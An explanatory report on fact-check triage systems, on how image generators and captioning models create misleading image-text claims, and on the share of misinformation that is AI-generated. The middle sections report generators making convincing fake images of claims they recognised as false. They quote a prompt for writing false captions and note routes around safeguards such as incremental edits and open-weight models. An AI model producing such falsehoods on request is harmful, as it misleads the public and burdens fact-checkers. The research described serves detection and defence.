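# Synthetic misinformation and the design of fact-check triage systems

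## What does a fact-check triage system do?

A fact-check triage system uses software and editorial rules to choose which items from a large stream of content human fact-checkers should look at, and in what order. Fact-checkers are journalists and researchers who test public statements against evidence and publish their findings, and they meet far more claims than they can investigate. *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack* (Cunliffe-Jones and Dudfield, 2025) gives figures for Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity whose AI work Dudfield leads. In July 2025, Full Fact's software found an average of 240,437 pieces of content a day that the charity or one of a dozen other organisations using its tools could in principle have checked. Full Fact writes at most ten full fact checks a day, or roughly one for every 24,000 items.

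Triage systems were first built when people wrote, photographed or edited nearly all false content. Generative models, which produce text, pictures or video on request, have since become a second source. Synthetic misinformation is false or misleading content whose text, image or both came from such a model, whatever the user intended. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated falsehoods made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checked by October 2026. Whether software built for human-made content still picks out the right items depends on what each of its parts does.

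### From post to published check

In an invented example, a post on a public social media page shows a photograph of patients on trolleys in a corridor, with three sentences underneath: "This was the emergency department in Derby last night. There are seven million patients on NHS waiting lists. By Christmas it will be ten million." (The NHS is Britain's National Health Service.) Such a post can pass through seven stages.

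| Stage | Input | Output | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | News sites, broadcasts, podcasts, social media pages | Text, split into sentences | No later stage can recover a claim from a source that nobody follows |
| Claim detection | Sentences | Checkable claims, labelled by type | A missed claim disappears; an opinion that slips through wastes a checker's time |
| Check-worthiness scoring | Checkable claims | A score for each claim | A harmful claim sinks below the part of the list that people read |
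| Claim matching | New claims and an archive of past checks | Likely repeats | After a missed repeat, checkers redo old work; after a false match, a correction lands on the wrong post |
| Prioritisation | A shortlist | The day's assignments | Hours go to a minor claim while a serious one spreads |
| Human checking | One claim | Evidence and a conclusion | A wrong conclusion misleads readers and harms the person it concerns |
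| Publication | A reviewed article | A web page, a machine-readable label, requests for correction | A sound check that few people see changes little |

Users of Full Fact's software choose the sources it monitors. The software converts everything into text and splits it into sentences, about a third of a million on a typical weekday. Staff still do some of the monitoring themselves, with one person following the morning's political interviews and others taking turns to search newspapers, websites and social media. This suggests the Derby post would enter the software as three sentences, without its photograph.

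Full Fact defines a claim as the checkable part of a sentence. To find claims, its engineers fine-tuned BERT, a Google model built to analyse language rather than write it, in 2019 by training it further on their own examples. *The UK's fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections* (Nyariki, 2025) reports that those examples carried tens of thousands of human annotations. The resulting classifier separates claims about quantities from claims about cause and effect, predictions and other types. Predictions such as "By Christmas it will be ten million" are dropped because nobody can verify them yet, and the volume falls from hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands.

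The system then scores each surviving claim for check-worthiness, which is how much it merits a fact-check given whether anyone can check it and whether the answer matters. Every morning the software shows the highest-scoring claims under topic headings. A separate classifier supplies the topics, 17 of which it learned from 10,000 labelled articles, according to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025). The charity has also begun to use generative models, chiefly for health claims in long videos. A model looks for passages that make specific claims, give specific advice or use emotive language, and staff watch the ones it ranks highest. In one popular two-hour podcast, the tool found the section with serious vaccine misinformation. However, *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (Lease and colleagues, 2024) describes check-worthiness as subjective and even personal, so a model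 that learns it from labelled examples also learns the labellers' priorities.

Claim matching means recognising that a new post repeats a claim already seen or checked. The sentence about seven million patients should trigger a match because it repeats a common error. The waiting-list figure counts cases, and one patient can be waiting for several treatments. Full Fact (2025), in *How does the Full Fact team choose what to fact check?*, reports well over 50 instances of this confusion. Full Fact's matching tool first converted each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The closer two arrows are in direction, the closer their sentences should be in meaning. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

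In practice this often confused different people or places. "Unemployment has risen in France" and "Unemployment has risen in Spain" differ by one word, but a check of the first doesn't apply to the second. The engineers therefore added a component that recognises names and another that labels parts of speech, and trained a neural network to estimate the probability of a match. More recently they added a generative model, which needs far fewer examples and so adapts more easily to new languages. Accuracy at this stage is especially important when a platform acts on the matches. Cunliffe-Jones and Dudfield cite an EU report that Meta used claim matching to label 27 million additional posts in six months of 2024. If 1% of those matches were wrong, 270,000 posts carried a label meant for a different claim.

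Cunliffe-Jones and Dudfield estimate that the list contains several dozen claims by this point. Editors choose among them by weighing prominence, repetition and potential harm. An error by the Prime Minister on national radio will usually take priority over the same error by a councillor on local radio. The waiting-list sentence may need only a message pointing its author to the existing article. The Derby sentence is harder because it means little without the photograph.

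A fact-checker who takes on the post first establishes what it asserts, then contacts the person who made the claim, gathers evidence and, where necessary, consults experts. Full Fact's *How we fact check* sets a target of at least two sources for the central point and requires a second researcher to review every article. For the photograph, the checker will probably try a reverse image search, which uses the picture as the query to find other copies online. If the same corridor appears in a news story from another town five years earlier, the Derby claim is false.

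After publishing a fact-check, the charity asks politicians, newspapers and broadcasters to correct the record, and it obtained 74 corrections and clarifications in 2025. It also labels each article with ClaimReview, a standard markup that lets search engines and other programs identify the claim and the verdict. The finished check goes into the archive that the matching software compares with new sentences.

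### Research tasks and measures

Computer scientists have divided the same work into tasks that they can test separately. In 2017, a team at the University of Texas at Arlington presented ClaimBuster, an early and influential system for picking out check-worthy sentences, which was first used on US presidential debates. The standard list of tasks now comes from CheckThat!, an annual evaluation in which research teams run their systems on shared data. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) lists five steps: judge whether a claim is check-worthy, retrieve earlier checks of similar claims, retrieve evidence, decide whether the claim is true, and write the article.

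Only the first two of these belong to triage. The rest are part of the checking itself, and how well AI systems perform there is a separate question. None of the tasks covers monitoring, since each starts from a given document or claim. The 2026 edition focuses even more on checking. Its three tasks, all involving text, are to find the scientific paper that a social media post alludes to, to verify claims about numbers and dates, and to write a full fact-checking article, a step the organisers added this year.

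Most results in this field come as precision, recall or F1. Suppose that 50 sentences out of 1,000 merit a check, and that a classifier flags 40 sentences, of which 30 are among the 50. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserve the flag: 30 out of 40, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the items sought that the classifier flags: 30 out of 50, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

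which here gives 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a system cannot earn a good F1 by flagging everything. A classifier that flagged all 1,000 sentences would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.05 and an F1 of about 0.10. Plain accuracy would be a poor guide, because a classifier that flagged nothing would be right about 950 sentences out of 1,000.

Volume makes precision hard to sustain. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of 300,000 sentences a day would produce 3,000 false leads, many times what a small team can read. Raising the threshold for a flag removes false leads but also loses genuine claims, which go unnoticed unless someone reads a sample of the rejected material. Full Fact's two descriptions of its system give no precision or recall for any stage, so how efficiently it discards material is much better documented than how well it keeps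 the right items.

### Three kinds of misleading picture

The photograph in the Derby post could mislead in three ways. It might be a miscaptioned image, meaning a real picture with a false account of what, where, when or whom it shows. Many research papers call this "out of context". It might be an edited image, meaning a real photograph that somebody has altered, for instance by adding patients or changing a sign on the wall. Or a model might have generated the whole scene. In each case, fact-checkers need to check the image-text claim, which is what the picture and words assert together. Checking them separately can miss a miscaptioned image, because the photograph may be authentic and the sentence may be true of some other night.

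Provenance and veracity are easy to confuse. Provenance is where a piece of content came from, including whether a model generated it, and veracity is whether the claim is true. Both AI-generated images and untouched photographs can accompany true or false claims. Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026) deals with an AI-generated clip that had been circulating since 2025 and was being shared in October 2026 with false claims about Ukrainian military losses. Knowing that the explosion is artificial rules the clip out as evidence, but determining whether Ukraine suffered the losses takes other evidence. The clip also shows that synthetic content can be reused in a new context, as old photographs are.

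### How much checking capacity exists

People have to do the checking, however good the software is. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), from the Reporters' Lab at Duke University, counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries on 1 June 2026, more than double the number ten years earlier but below the 2024 peak of 464. Only 10 projects opened during 2025, while more than 30 stopped publishing.

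Most fact-checking organisations are small. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) draws on a survey of 141 members of the network, the profession's main international body. Of these, 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees, 74.5% had budgets under $500,000, and 38.3% had cut staff during the year. Three quarters called their finances vulnerable or in crisis. Just over half had built AI tools into their work, and 49.6% called deepfakes and synthetic media a major challenge.

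Much of the financial strain traces back to Meta, which pays outside organisations to check posts on its platforms. In January 2025, it announced the end of that programme in the United States. Nearly 160 projects around the world, about a third of the total, were taking part at the time, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025). Meta's average share of the network members' revenue fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025. Many of the programmes abroad were still running in June 2026, according to *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026), a report from the profession's annual conference.

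In September Meta began to test Community Notes, corrections that ordinary users write and rate, in 16 Latin American countries. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) describes the test as a step towards replacing professional fact-checkers there, with no date for the change. Mantzarlis's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026) found a note on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that notes label twice as many posts a day as its American fact-checking programme did. Both statements can be true, because the 3.0% measures overlap with one agency's choices and Meta's figure measures total output.

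Full Fact has lost capacity too. In 2024 it received more than £1 million of its £2.9 million income from Google or funds that Google supports, and in October 2025 it announced that all of this support had ended. Tobitt (2026), in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m*, reports that it then cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its workforce, and is probably producing fewer fact checks than a year before. It kept the rights to its software. Even before the cuts, its average output was far below the ceiling of ten checks a day. Full Fact (2026), in its *Annual Review 2025*, counts just over 643 fact checks for the whole year, fewer than two a day.

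### Assumptions that machine generation might upset

Because fact-checkers can check so few claims, a triage system relies on patterns in how people have made and spread falsehoods. One pattern is that making a false claim takes effort. Someone has to write the story, find a suitable photograph or learn to edit one, which limits how many distinct falsehoods compete for a place on the shortlist. The *Full Fact Report 2026* (Full Fact, 2026) describes synthetic media as becoming cheaper, faster and more convincing. If new falsehoods multiply while the number of checkers stays the same, either the shortlist becomes too long for editors to read or it leaves out more of the harmful claims.

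Claim matching saves work only if repeats look alike. People who copy a post usually keep most of its wording and its picture, but a generative model can restate one claim in a hundred ways and supply a new image for each. Reverse image search relies on a picture having an original that can be found. A generated image of a corridor in Derby has no earlier photograph to find, so a search can at best turn up previous copies of the same fake, as might have happened with the mushroom cloud image.

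The trained components also depend on future falsehoods resembling past ones. BERT was trained to classify claims using sentences that people had labelled, and the matching software compares new sentences with checks that Full Fact has published. Such a system is well suited to catching the waiting-list error, because politicians and newspapers keep repeating it. A story that a generative model has just invented has no published check to match, and its style may be unlike anything in the training data.

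## How do ordinary image generators and captioning models produce misleading content?

Cross-modal generation means producing an image from a caption or a caption from an image. Both are everyday uses of generative models. A council might generate a picture for a leaflet about flooding, and a newspaper might generate descriptions of its photographs for blind readers. The output can mislead even when nobody has asked for anything false, because a picture and a caption rarely contain the same information and the model has to fill in what is missing.

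Image generators and captioning models produce misleading content in three situations. In an innocent request, the user wants something honest, but the model adds or drops an important detail. In a plain request, the user openly asks for a picture or caption that makes a false claim. In deliberate evasion, the user disguises a request that the model would otherwise refuse. Evidence about one situation is often of little use for understanding the others.

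### From a caption to a picture

In an invented example, a press photographer takes a picture of three adults and a child wading through knee-deep water, past brick houses and a parked white van. The photograph is real and its caption is true: "Residents leave Mill Street in Hereford after the River Wye burst its banks on Sunday."

Shalabi, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Text Out-Of-Context Detection Using Synthetic Multimodal Misinformation*, generated new images and captions from a large collection of captioned news photographs to train a detector of miscaptioned images. They used Stable Diffusion v1.4, a public image generator released in 2022, to generate a new image (I′) from each original caption (C). They used BLIP-2, a vision-language model that takes images and text as input and writes text about them, to generate a new caption (C′) from each original image (I). Newer systems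 are far better, but these two show the mechanism clearly.

Stable Diffusion turns a caption into a picture in four steps:

1. A text encoder converts the caption into vectors. Shalabi and colleagues used the encoder from CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with captions, whose vectors for "flooded street" lie close to its vectors for pictures of flooded streets.
2. The generator starts from random noise. This is a small grid of numbers that stands for a picture in compressed form, and a number called the seed fixes its starting values.
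3. A neural network removes the noise little by little. During training it saw pictures with noise added and learned to estimate the noise. A mechanism called cross-attention lets each part of the grid draw on the caption's vectors, so the grid moves towards pictures that suit the words. Shalabi and colleagues used 500 of these denoising steps.
4. A decoder expands the grid into an image of 512 by 512 pixels.

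A setting called the guidance scale controls how closely the picture follows the words. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the caption and once without it, and usually combines the two like this:

estimate used = estimate without caption + s × (estimate with caption − estimate without caption)

Here, s is the guidance scale. When s is 1, the generator uses only the estimate made with the caption. Larger values make the picture match the caption more closely and reduce the variety of the results, but no value of s can add information that the caption leaves out.

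The Hereford caption leaves out details such as the depth of the water, the number of people, the look of the houses and the weather, but a picture of the flood has to show water of some depth. The generator adds missing details that its training pictures make likely, and these can change with each new seed. One picture may show ankle-deep water, and the next may show water up to the window sills and a child on the roof of a car. News photographs tend to show floods at their worst, so the generated pictures may well skew towards dramatic scenes.

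Suppose the council puts this picture above the true caption on its web page. Readers will probably take it for a photograph of Mill Street. The street never looked like that and those people don't exist, so the image-text claim is false, even though every word on the page is accurate and nobody asked for a falsehood.

### From a picture to a caption

A vision-language model writes a caption one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each position it estimates

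P(x_m | I, x_1, …, x_{m−1}),

the probability of each possible next word x_m given the image I and the words written so far. After "a group of people walking through a flooded", the word "street" gets a high probability and "library" a low one. The probabilities reflect the captions that accompanied similar pictures in training. They don't measure whether the finished sentence is true. Shalabi and colleagues had BLIP-2 write several captions for each photograph and then condensed them into one.

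For the Hereford photograph, a captioning model might produce "a group of people walking through a flooded street". That is correct, but it also fits thousands of other photographs. The picture is news because of who the people are, which street it is and when the river rose, none of which is visible. *Beyond Vision* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of captions, which often omit an event's background, timing and outcome, and the names of those involved.

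*MUNIChus* (Chen, Plum and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of BBC photographs and captions in nine languages. For one photograph, the BBC's caption named Michelle O'Neill and Emma Little-Pengelly at a ceremony in Belfast, but BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, produced "A crowd of people standing around each other." The generated caption makes no false claim, but it separates the photograph from its context. Whoever posts the photograph next can then supply a different context, which is how miscaptioned images have always worked.

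Users can get more detailed captions by asking for them. Chen and colleagues also gave models the news article along with the photograph and told them to include names, places and organisations. One BBC picture showed Patricia Tomlinson and her friends arranging flowers at Oak Court in Blaby. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated a caption describing residents enjoying a flower-arranging class there, which gave the correct place but left out Tomlinson's name. "Residents" and "class" may come from the article, but the BBC's caption supports neither. The team didn't measure how often names and places were wrong, partly because name-recognition software works poorly in languages such as Sinhala and Urdu, so examples like this illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

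Captioning models differ in how often they name people and places. *A Benchmarking Methodology to Assess Open-Source Video Large Language Models* (2026) compared captions for news videos, including one about Malcolm Metcalf, who was completing 90 challenges before turning 90. Google's Gemma 3 gave his name and age correctly, while LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored zero for named people and places. Gemma 3 could also read names from on-screen text, which is a much safer way to identify a person or place than a face or a landscape.

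Without an article or readable text, a model that has to name a photograph's place or date can only guess. In *NewsRECON*, Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues (2026) asked five fairly small open models when and where photographs from *The New York Times* were taken. The models gave the exact place for 16.0% to 32.5% of the photographs and the exact date for 0.8% to 3.2%. Larger models probably do better on places because they have learned more landmarks, but a photograph of a flood, for example, seldom shows what day it was taken. Background material helped the models on average, but in a sample of 50 photographs, adding related news articles corrected five of one model's wrong locations and made six correct ones wrong.

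Even when a request is innocent, the same model tends to leave facts out if asked to describe an image and to guess confidently if asked for its location. The guess is more dangerous because it looks like an answer. Qwen2.5VL was the best of the five models at naming places and dates when asked for them. But when Tonglet and colleagues had it write news captions and used those captions to search for related articles, the search mostly failed because the captions were too generic.

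Models also make mistakes about what is visible. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), which describes a system for marking unsupported passages in models' descriptions of images, sorts these mistakes into inventions, mischaracterisations, misread writing, miscounted objects and other errors. In the Hereford photograph, a model might invent a rescue boat, describe a white van as an ambulance, misread a street sign or count six people instead of four. Most such errors are harmless, but calling the van an ambulance would make an inconvenience look like an emergency.

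### The flood photograph in both directions

Shalabi and colleagues generated every new picture and caption from an original. Ordinary users can also feed one model's output to another, so errors accumulate. The table shows single steps and then a chain, using the Hereford photograph as the example.

| Step | Possible result | Where a false claim can enter |
|---|---|---|
| True caption to picture | A street under waist-deep water | Readers take the invented depth, houses and people for a record of Mill Street |
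| Real photograph to plain caption | "A group of people walking through a flooded street" | Someone adds the wrong town or year when reposting it |
| Real photograph to news-style caption | "Families flee their homes in Gloucester" | The model guesses the town |
| Plain caption back to picture | A different street with different people | Nothing connects the picture with Hereford any more, and it can pass for evidence of another flood |

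The last row is the hardest for a fact-checker because reverse image search fails, as it would for a generated corridor in Derby, and the caption contains no name or date to look up. Each of these outcomes still requires somebody to publish the result as a record of a real event, so a picture that stays in a leaflet under the word "illustration" misleads nobody.

### What happens when the user asks for a falsehood?

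In *Latent Multimodal Reconstruction for Misinformation Detection*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) directly compared innocent and dishonest requests. They also wanted training material for detectors, and looked for instructions that would make a model write believable false captions. They gave LLaVA-1.6, an open vision-language model, 1,000 news photographs with their true captions and tried many wordings of the request. Then they showed the same model the true and generated captions and asked whether each was truthful.

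Ordinary captioning requests usually produce vague captions rather than false ones. The prompt "Provide a caption for the image" produced captions that shared only 7% of their words with the originals. The model then sorted true captions from generated ones with 42.5% accuracy, which is worse than chance, but the generated captions usually contained no falsehood to detect. Papadopoulos and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the captions were generic or truthful, like "a group of people walking through a flooded street".

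Explicit requests for falsehoods produced captions that were easier to detect. The model sorted the captions with 83.5% accuracy when the instruction was "Create a false caption for the image to propagate misinformation", and with 81.0% accuracy when it was "Create fake news based on the image". The researchers then chose four other instructions, whose wording they withheld from publication, and the model sorted the resulting captions with only 57% to 75% accuracy. With these instructions, a model small enough to run on a single computer described a protest against austerity as one in favour of it, and people evacuated after heavy flooding as "enjoying a leisurely swim in the flooded streets". One model's judgement of its own work is a weak test, since other models or human readers might catch more of the false captions or fewer.

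The choice of model mattered as much as the wording. GPT-4o Mini, a commercial model, often refused to write false captions. Three open models kept producing plain descriptions, rewordings of the original or overly simple falsehoods. The researchers didn't need to trick GPT-4o Mini, because LLaVA, another open model, wrote the false captions they asked for. Someone with worse motives could also switch models, so one company's refusals protect the public only to the extent that other models refuse too.

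### Plain requests to current image generators

The best evidence on current image generators comes from *False Claims, Credible Images* (Ye, Li and colleagues, October 2026). Its test, EPIREAL-BENCH, contains 1,000 false claims about real people, places and organisations, divided equally among ten subjects such as elections, health and disasters. The team generated most of the claims with a language model and collected the rest. Five people then checked that each claim was specific, plausible and definitely false.

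The researchers put every claim into ten visual formats, including a newspaper page, a television news screen, a social media post, an official document and a documentary photograph. They sent the resulting 10,000 prompts to four commercial generators. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored each picture from 1 to 5 for how clearly and convincingly it presented the claim, and only a 5 counted as a success. In a separate test, the researchers asked each generator whether the claims were true.

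| Generator | All formats | Social media posts | Documentary photographs | Claims about disasters | Claims recognised as false when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 77.01% | 93.9% | 23.9% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 55.82% | 68.4% | 17.5% | 48.8% | 100% |
| Grok Imagen 2.0 (xAI) | 89.43% | 94.7% | 74.6% | 93.0% | 58.43% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash (ByteDance) | 73.20% | 91.9% | 23.0% | 79.3% | 45.91% |

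The average success rate across the four generators was about 74%. The prompts asked plainly for false claims and didn't try to get around safeguards. Since a score of 4 counted as a failure, the remaining 26% includes incomplete pictures as well as refusals, so the figures don't show how often each generator refused.

GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 recognised all 1,000 claims as false when asked, yet turned most of them into convincing pictures. The two models could tell true claims from false ones, since they also accepted at least 98% of a set of true claims. Ye and colleagues conclude that safeguards check what a picture shows rather than what it asserts. A newspaper page about a cancelled election contains no violence or nudity, so a filter that looks for those would not block it. Grok Imagen 2.0 and Seedream 5.0 Flash have the further problem that they failed to recognise about half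 of the claims as false.

One remedy is to instruct the generator to check a claim before drawing it and to refuse anything it can't verify. When Ye and colleagues added this instruction, most of the generators produced far fewer successful fakes. But refusing unverified claims would probably also block many honest requests about recent events, which a model may have no information about.

Documentary photographs had the lowest success rate for all four models, by a wide margin for GPT-Image-2 and Seedream 5.0 Flash. Ye and colleagues attribute this to stronger safeguards for photographs, but the format itself may explain much of it. A newspaper page can state a false claim in its headline, whereas a photograph of a flooded street can't show that the flood happened in Hereford or that the council caused it. GPT-Image-2's photographs scored 3.99 out of 5 on average, which suggests that many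 of them conveyed part of the claim. On social media, the caption usually supplies the rest, so the low success rates for photographs probably understate what a user can achieve with image-text claims.

EPIREAL-BENCH can't distinguish liars from people who are mistaken, because someone who believed a false rumour could request a picture of it with the same prompt and get an equally misleading result. The benchmark also doesn't show how many people make such requests or how many viewers would believe the pictures. AI judges rated the credibility of GPT-Image-2's pictures from plain prompts at about 4.1 out of 5, but these ratings don't measure whether people would believe them.

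### What current generators add

Newer generators mislead partly because they fill gaps as Stable Diffusion v1.4 did, and partly because they fill them better. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the systems available on 1 October 2026. By then OpenAI had followed GPT-Image-2 with GPT Image 2.5. The review relies on companies' descriptions of their own products, so it is a better guide to what the systems offer than to how reliably they work.

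Image generators can now produce legible text, which is an important change. Stable Diffusion v1.4 rarely spelled a shop sign correctly, but current models can lay out posters, notices and whole pages in several languages. For the Hereford flood, a generator could add a correct street sign or produce an evacuation notice with a council's letterhead. Wu and colleagues point out that the same ability is useful to designers and translators, which makes it hard to restrict.

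Several generators can also search the web before or while generating an image, which the review calls grounding. Google offers this in Nano Banana 2 and the more expensive Nano Banana Pro, and ByteDance offers it in Seedream 5.0 Lite. An older model asked for Mill Street would have invented the houses, and a local resident could have spotted the mistake. A model that can search may get the houses, the shopfronts and even the weather right, so that the water is the only false thing in the picture. This helps an innocent user who wants a realistic illustration, but it also removes errors that would have warned readers.

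Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14 reference images and can keep five characters consistent across pictures. A user could generate images that show the same family on the same flooded street from several angles. A fact-checker would normally treat several matching photographs as stronger evidence than one, but these would all come from the same source.

Low prices make it practical to generate many versions and keep the best. Google's Nano Banana 2 Lite and the cheaper versions of Seedream 5.0 are sold for this kind of bulk use. Users can also correct a picture by asking for changes in conversation, such as a sharper sign or fewer people. A user might be able to build up a forbidden picture through a series of small edits, depending on how a company's filters treat each step. Wu and colleagues recommend testing such sequences but report no success rate for them.

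With some generators, people don't have to evade a company's controls. Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 has open weights, so anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own equipment. When they do, Alibaba can't refuse a request, suspend an account or keep a log. Licences and the law still apply, but they are enforced only after the picture exists, if at all. Tests of commercial services, such as EPIREAL-BENCH, therefore provide little evidence about the people most determined to deceive.

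### The Google Earth tool

A feature that Google added to Google Earth in July 2026 shows how similar innocent and dishonest requests can be. When a user clicked "Create image", the tool captured the current map view, and Nano Banana 2 used it as the basis for a new picture (Google, *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*). *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (Horowitz, 2026) announced the tool on 30 July and suggested uses such as restoring the ruins of Pompeii, turning an empty lot in Tokyo into a shopping district and adding a cabin to a lakeside plot.

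Each suggestion is for a realistic view of something that isn't there. The software treats a planner's request for a cabin by a real lake the same way as a propagandist's request for a missile site in a real desert. The cabin picture could also mislead if an estate agent's client thought it showed an existing building.

When the news agency AFP tested Google's new AI tool for satellite images on 31 July, it produced fake views of flooding across Bangladesh, a blast in Paris, an Iranian nuclear site and a bomb crater in Russia (The Straits Times, *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that other users began making fake images of disasters and military installations almost immediately. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies images of conflicts, argued that misinformation was perhaps the tool's only practical use.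 That goes too far, since Google said that mapping professionals had found it useful. The company withdrew the tool on 31 July, after roughly one day in public.

Google told Axios that pictures generated with its satellite image editor carried watermarks and didn't appear in the main version of Google Earth for others to see (*Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry*, 2026). The Straits Times adds that the watermarks were invisible, so software can detect them but a casual viewer can't. Google's policy also forbade misinformation. People still took screenshots and posted them elsewhere, and Google cited those screenshots when it withdrew the tool.

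The choice of Google Earth made fact-checking harder, because fact-checkers establish where a photograph was taken by comparing its roads, rivers and rooftops with Google Earth's satellite pictures. A fake flood built on a Google Earth view of Hereford would pass that comparison, since its roads and rooftops came from Google Earth.

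## How much of the misinformation in circulation is machine-generated, and how does it spread?

Recent counts put AI-generated or AI-altered material at between an eighth and a third of the misinformation examined. Each count starts from items that fact-checkers or social media users had already picked out, because nobody has a random sample of false posts. The counts therefore reflect what those people noticed as well as what was circulating.

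Full Fact is a British charity, and its figure of nearly a quarter covers only its own work. Every month, the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) counts the articles published by its member fact-checking organisations across Europe. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) gives the count for June 2026. The *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) from ImageWhisperer, an online tool for verifying images, covers fact-checks from 49 organisations worldwide. The other main source is CONVEX, a dataset of misleading posts on X paired with the Community Notes that users wrote about them. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) describes how the dataset was built.

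| Source | Period | What it counts | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact | Published October 2026 | Everything the charity checks | Nearly 25% |
| EDMO | December 2025 | 1,605 fact-checking articles | 16% |
| EDMO | June 2026 | 1,361 fact-checking articles | 15% |
| ImageWhisperer | January to May 2026 | 3,876 fact-checked claims | 32% |
| CONVEX, images | January 2021 to January 2026 | 66,135 pairs of a post and a note | 16.3% |
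| CONVEX, videos | January 2021 to January 2026 | 86,131 pairs of a post and a note | 12.8% |

### What fact-checkers find

AI-generated images used to be rare in fact-checkers' work. The usual baseline is AMMeBa, a large collection of images and videos from professional fact-checks (Dufour et al., 2024). *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation* (Borenstein, Warren et al., 2026) reanalysed a part of AMMeBa from March 2022 to October 2023, in which human annotators had marked 21 images as AI-generated and 1,723 as having a false context. Even in 2024, Full Fact saw so little AI content that it expected AI to be a relatively small part of the problem in 2025, but its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* describes a "step change in volume".

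The European figures have gone up and down since then. EDMO announced a record share in October 2025 and another in December, when 252 articles dealt with AI content. The share dropped to roughly 11% in May 2026 and returned to 15% in June. EDMO thinks the World Cup probably caused the June rise, because people were making AI videos, many of them sexualised, of fans in the stadiums. A single craze can apparently move the monthly figure by several points. The number of contributing organisations also changes, and fell from 38 in December to 32 in June. Because EDMO counts articles, a fake that ten members debunk separately counts ten times.

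ImageWhisperer merges repeated claims, but its figure has other weaknesses. ImageWhisperer runs more than 65 searches, for words such as "fake" and "election", on Google's index of fact-checks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, then sorts the results by type and technique, but ImageWhisperer does not report how accurate this sorting is. The searches favour English, and 31% of the claims are aimed at South Asia but only 5% at Europe.

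The "AI-involved" category also includes 200 fabricated screenshots, collages and altered text labels, all of which people can make with ordinary editing software. Without them, the share falls from 32% to 27%. Figures for shorter periods are even less reliable. ImageWhisperer's *Bi-weekly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) put the share at 30% for 1 to 15 February, and ImageWhisperer then put it at 40% for 4 to 18 February, although the two periods mostly overlap. The monthly figures for January to May range from 25% to 35% and show no steady rise.

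### What users of X report

CONVEX is much larger and depends on a different group of people. Chrysidis and colleagues began with about 1.8 million notes that called a post misleading. They kept those containing words such as "photo" or "footage", and collected the posts with their pictures, videos and engagement figures. They then labelled each pair as miscaptioned, edited or AI-generated:

1. A program searched the note for telltale phrases, such as "reused photo", "photoshopped" or "AI-generated".
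2. Gemma 3 chose a label after seeing the post, its picture or video, and the note.
3. If the two labels disagreed, Gemma 3 tried again with the program's label in front of it, and the majority of the three labels won.

Of the image pairs, 60.2% were miscaptioned, 23.3% edited and 16.3% AI-generated. Of the video pairs, 75.6% were miscaptioned, 9.3% edited and 12.8% AI-generated. The researchers checked 600 pairs by hand, 100 from each of the three categories for images and for videos. For images, they agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" labels, 95% of the "edited" labels and 92% of the "miscaptioned" labels. For videos, they agreed with 87%, 88% and 91%, respectively.

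Even these low error rates leave the totals somewhat uncertain, because the miscaptioned category is so large. An 8% error rate there amounts to nearly 5% of all image pairs. The AI share would be about 21% if every wrongly labelled image were really AI-generated, and about 15% if none were.

The labels also depend on the notes being right. If a contributor mistakes a real photograph for a generated one, the note will probably mislead Gemma 3. Some contributors support their verdicts with links to answers from chatbots such as Grok and ChatGPT, so a label can depend on another model's output. Contributors may also be mistaking generated images for real ones more often, since the detection tools that Chrysidis and colleagues tested missed more AI-generated images in late 2025 than in early 2023.

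The number of AI-generated images in CONVEX rose from 1,524 in 2023 to 3,822 in 2024 and 5,520 in 2025. X only introduced notes on images in May 2023, which explains part of the growth, but the growth of Community Notes can't explain all of it because the volume of edited content stayed fairly level. Several jumps in AI-generated content followed the release of popular generators, including OpenAI's free image generation in ChatGPT in April 2025 and its video model Sora 2. The timing suggests that easier access increased the supply, although news events and changes in what contributors look for could produce similar jumps.

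### Why the figures differ

Part of the gap between 13% and 32% arises because the sources use different denominators. Full Fact and EDMO include politicians' statements and newspaper errors, few of which involve a generated picture, while CONVEX includes only posts whose notes mention an image or a video. If fact-checkers' AI cases are mostly visual, AI's share of the visual misinformation they check must be well above a quarter at Full Fact and above 15% in EDMO's network, which makes the gap with CONVEX even wider than the table suggests. Dates explain some of this gap, since CONVEX includes years when generators were poor and ends in January 2026.

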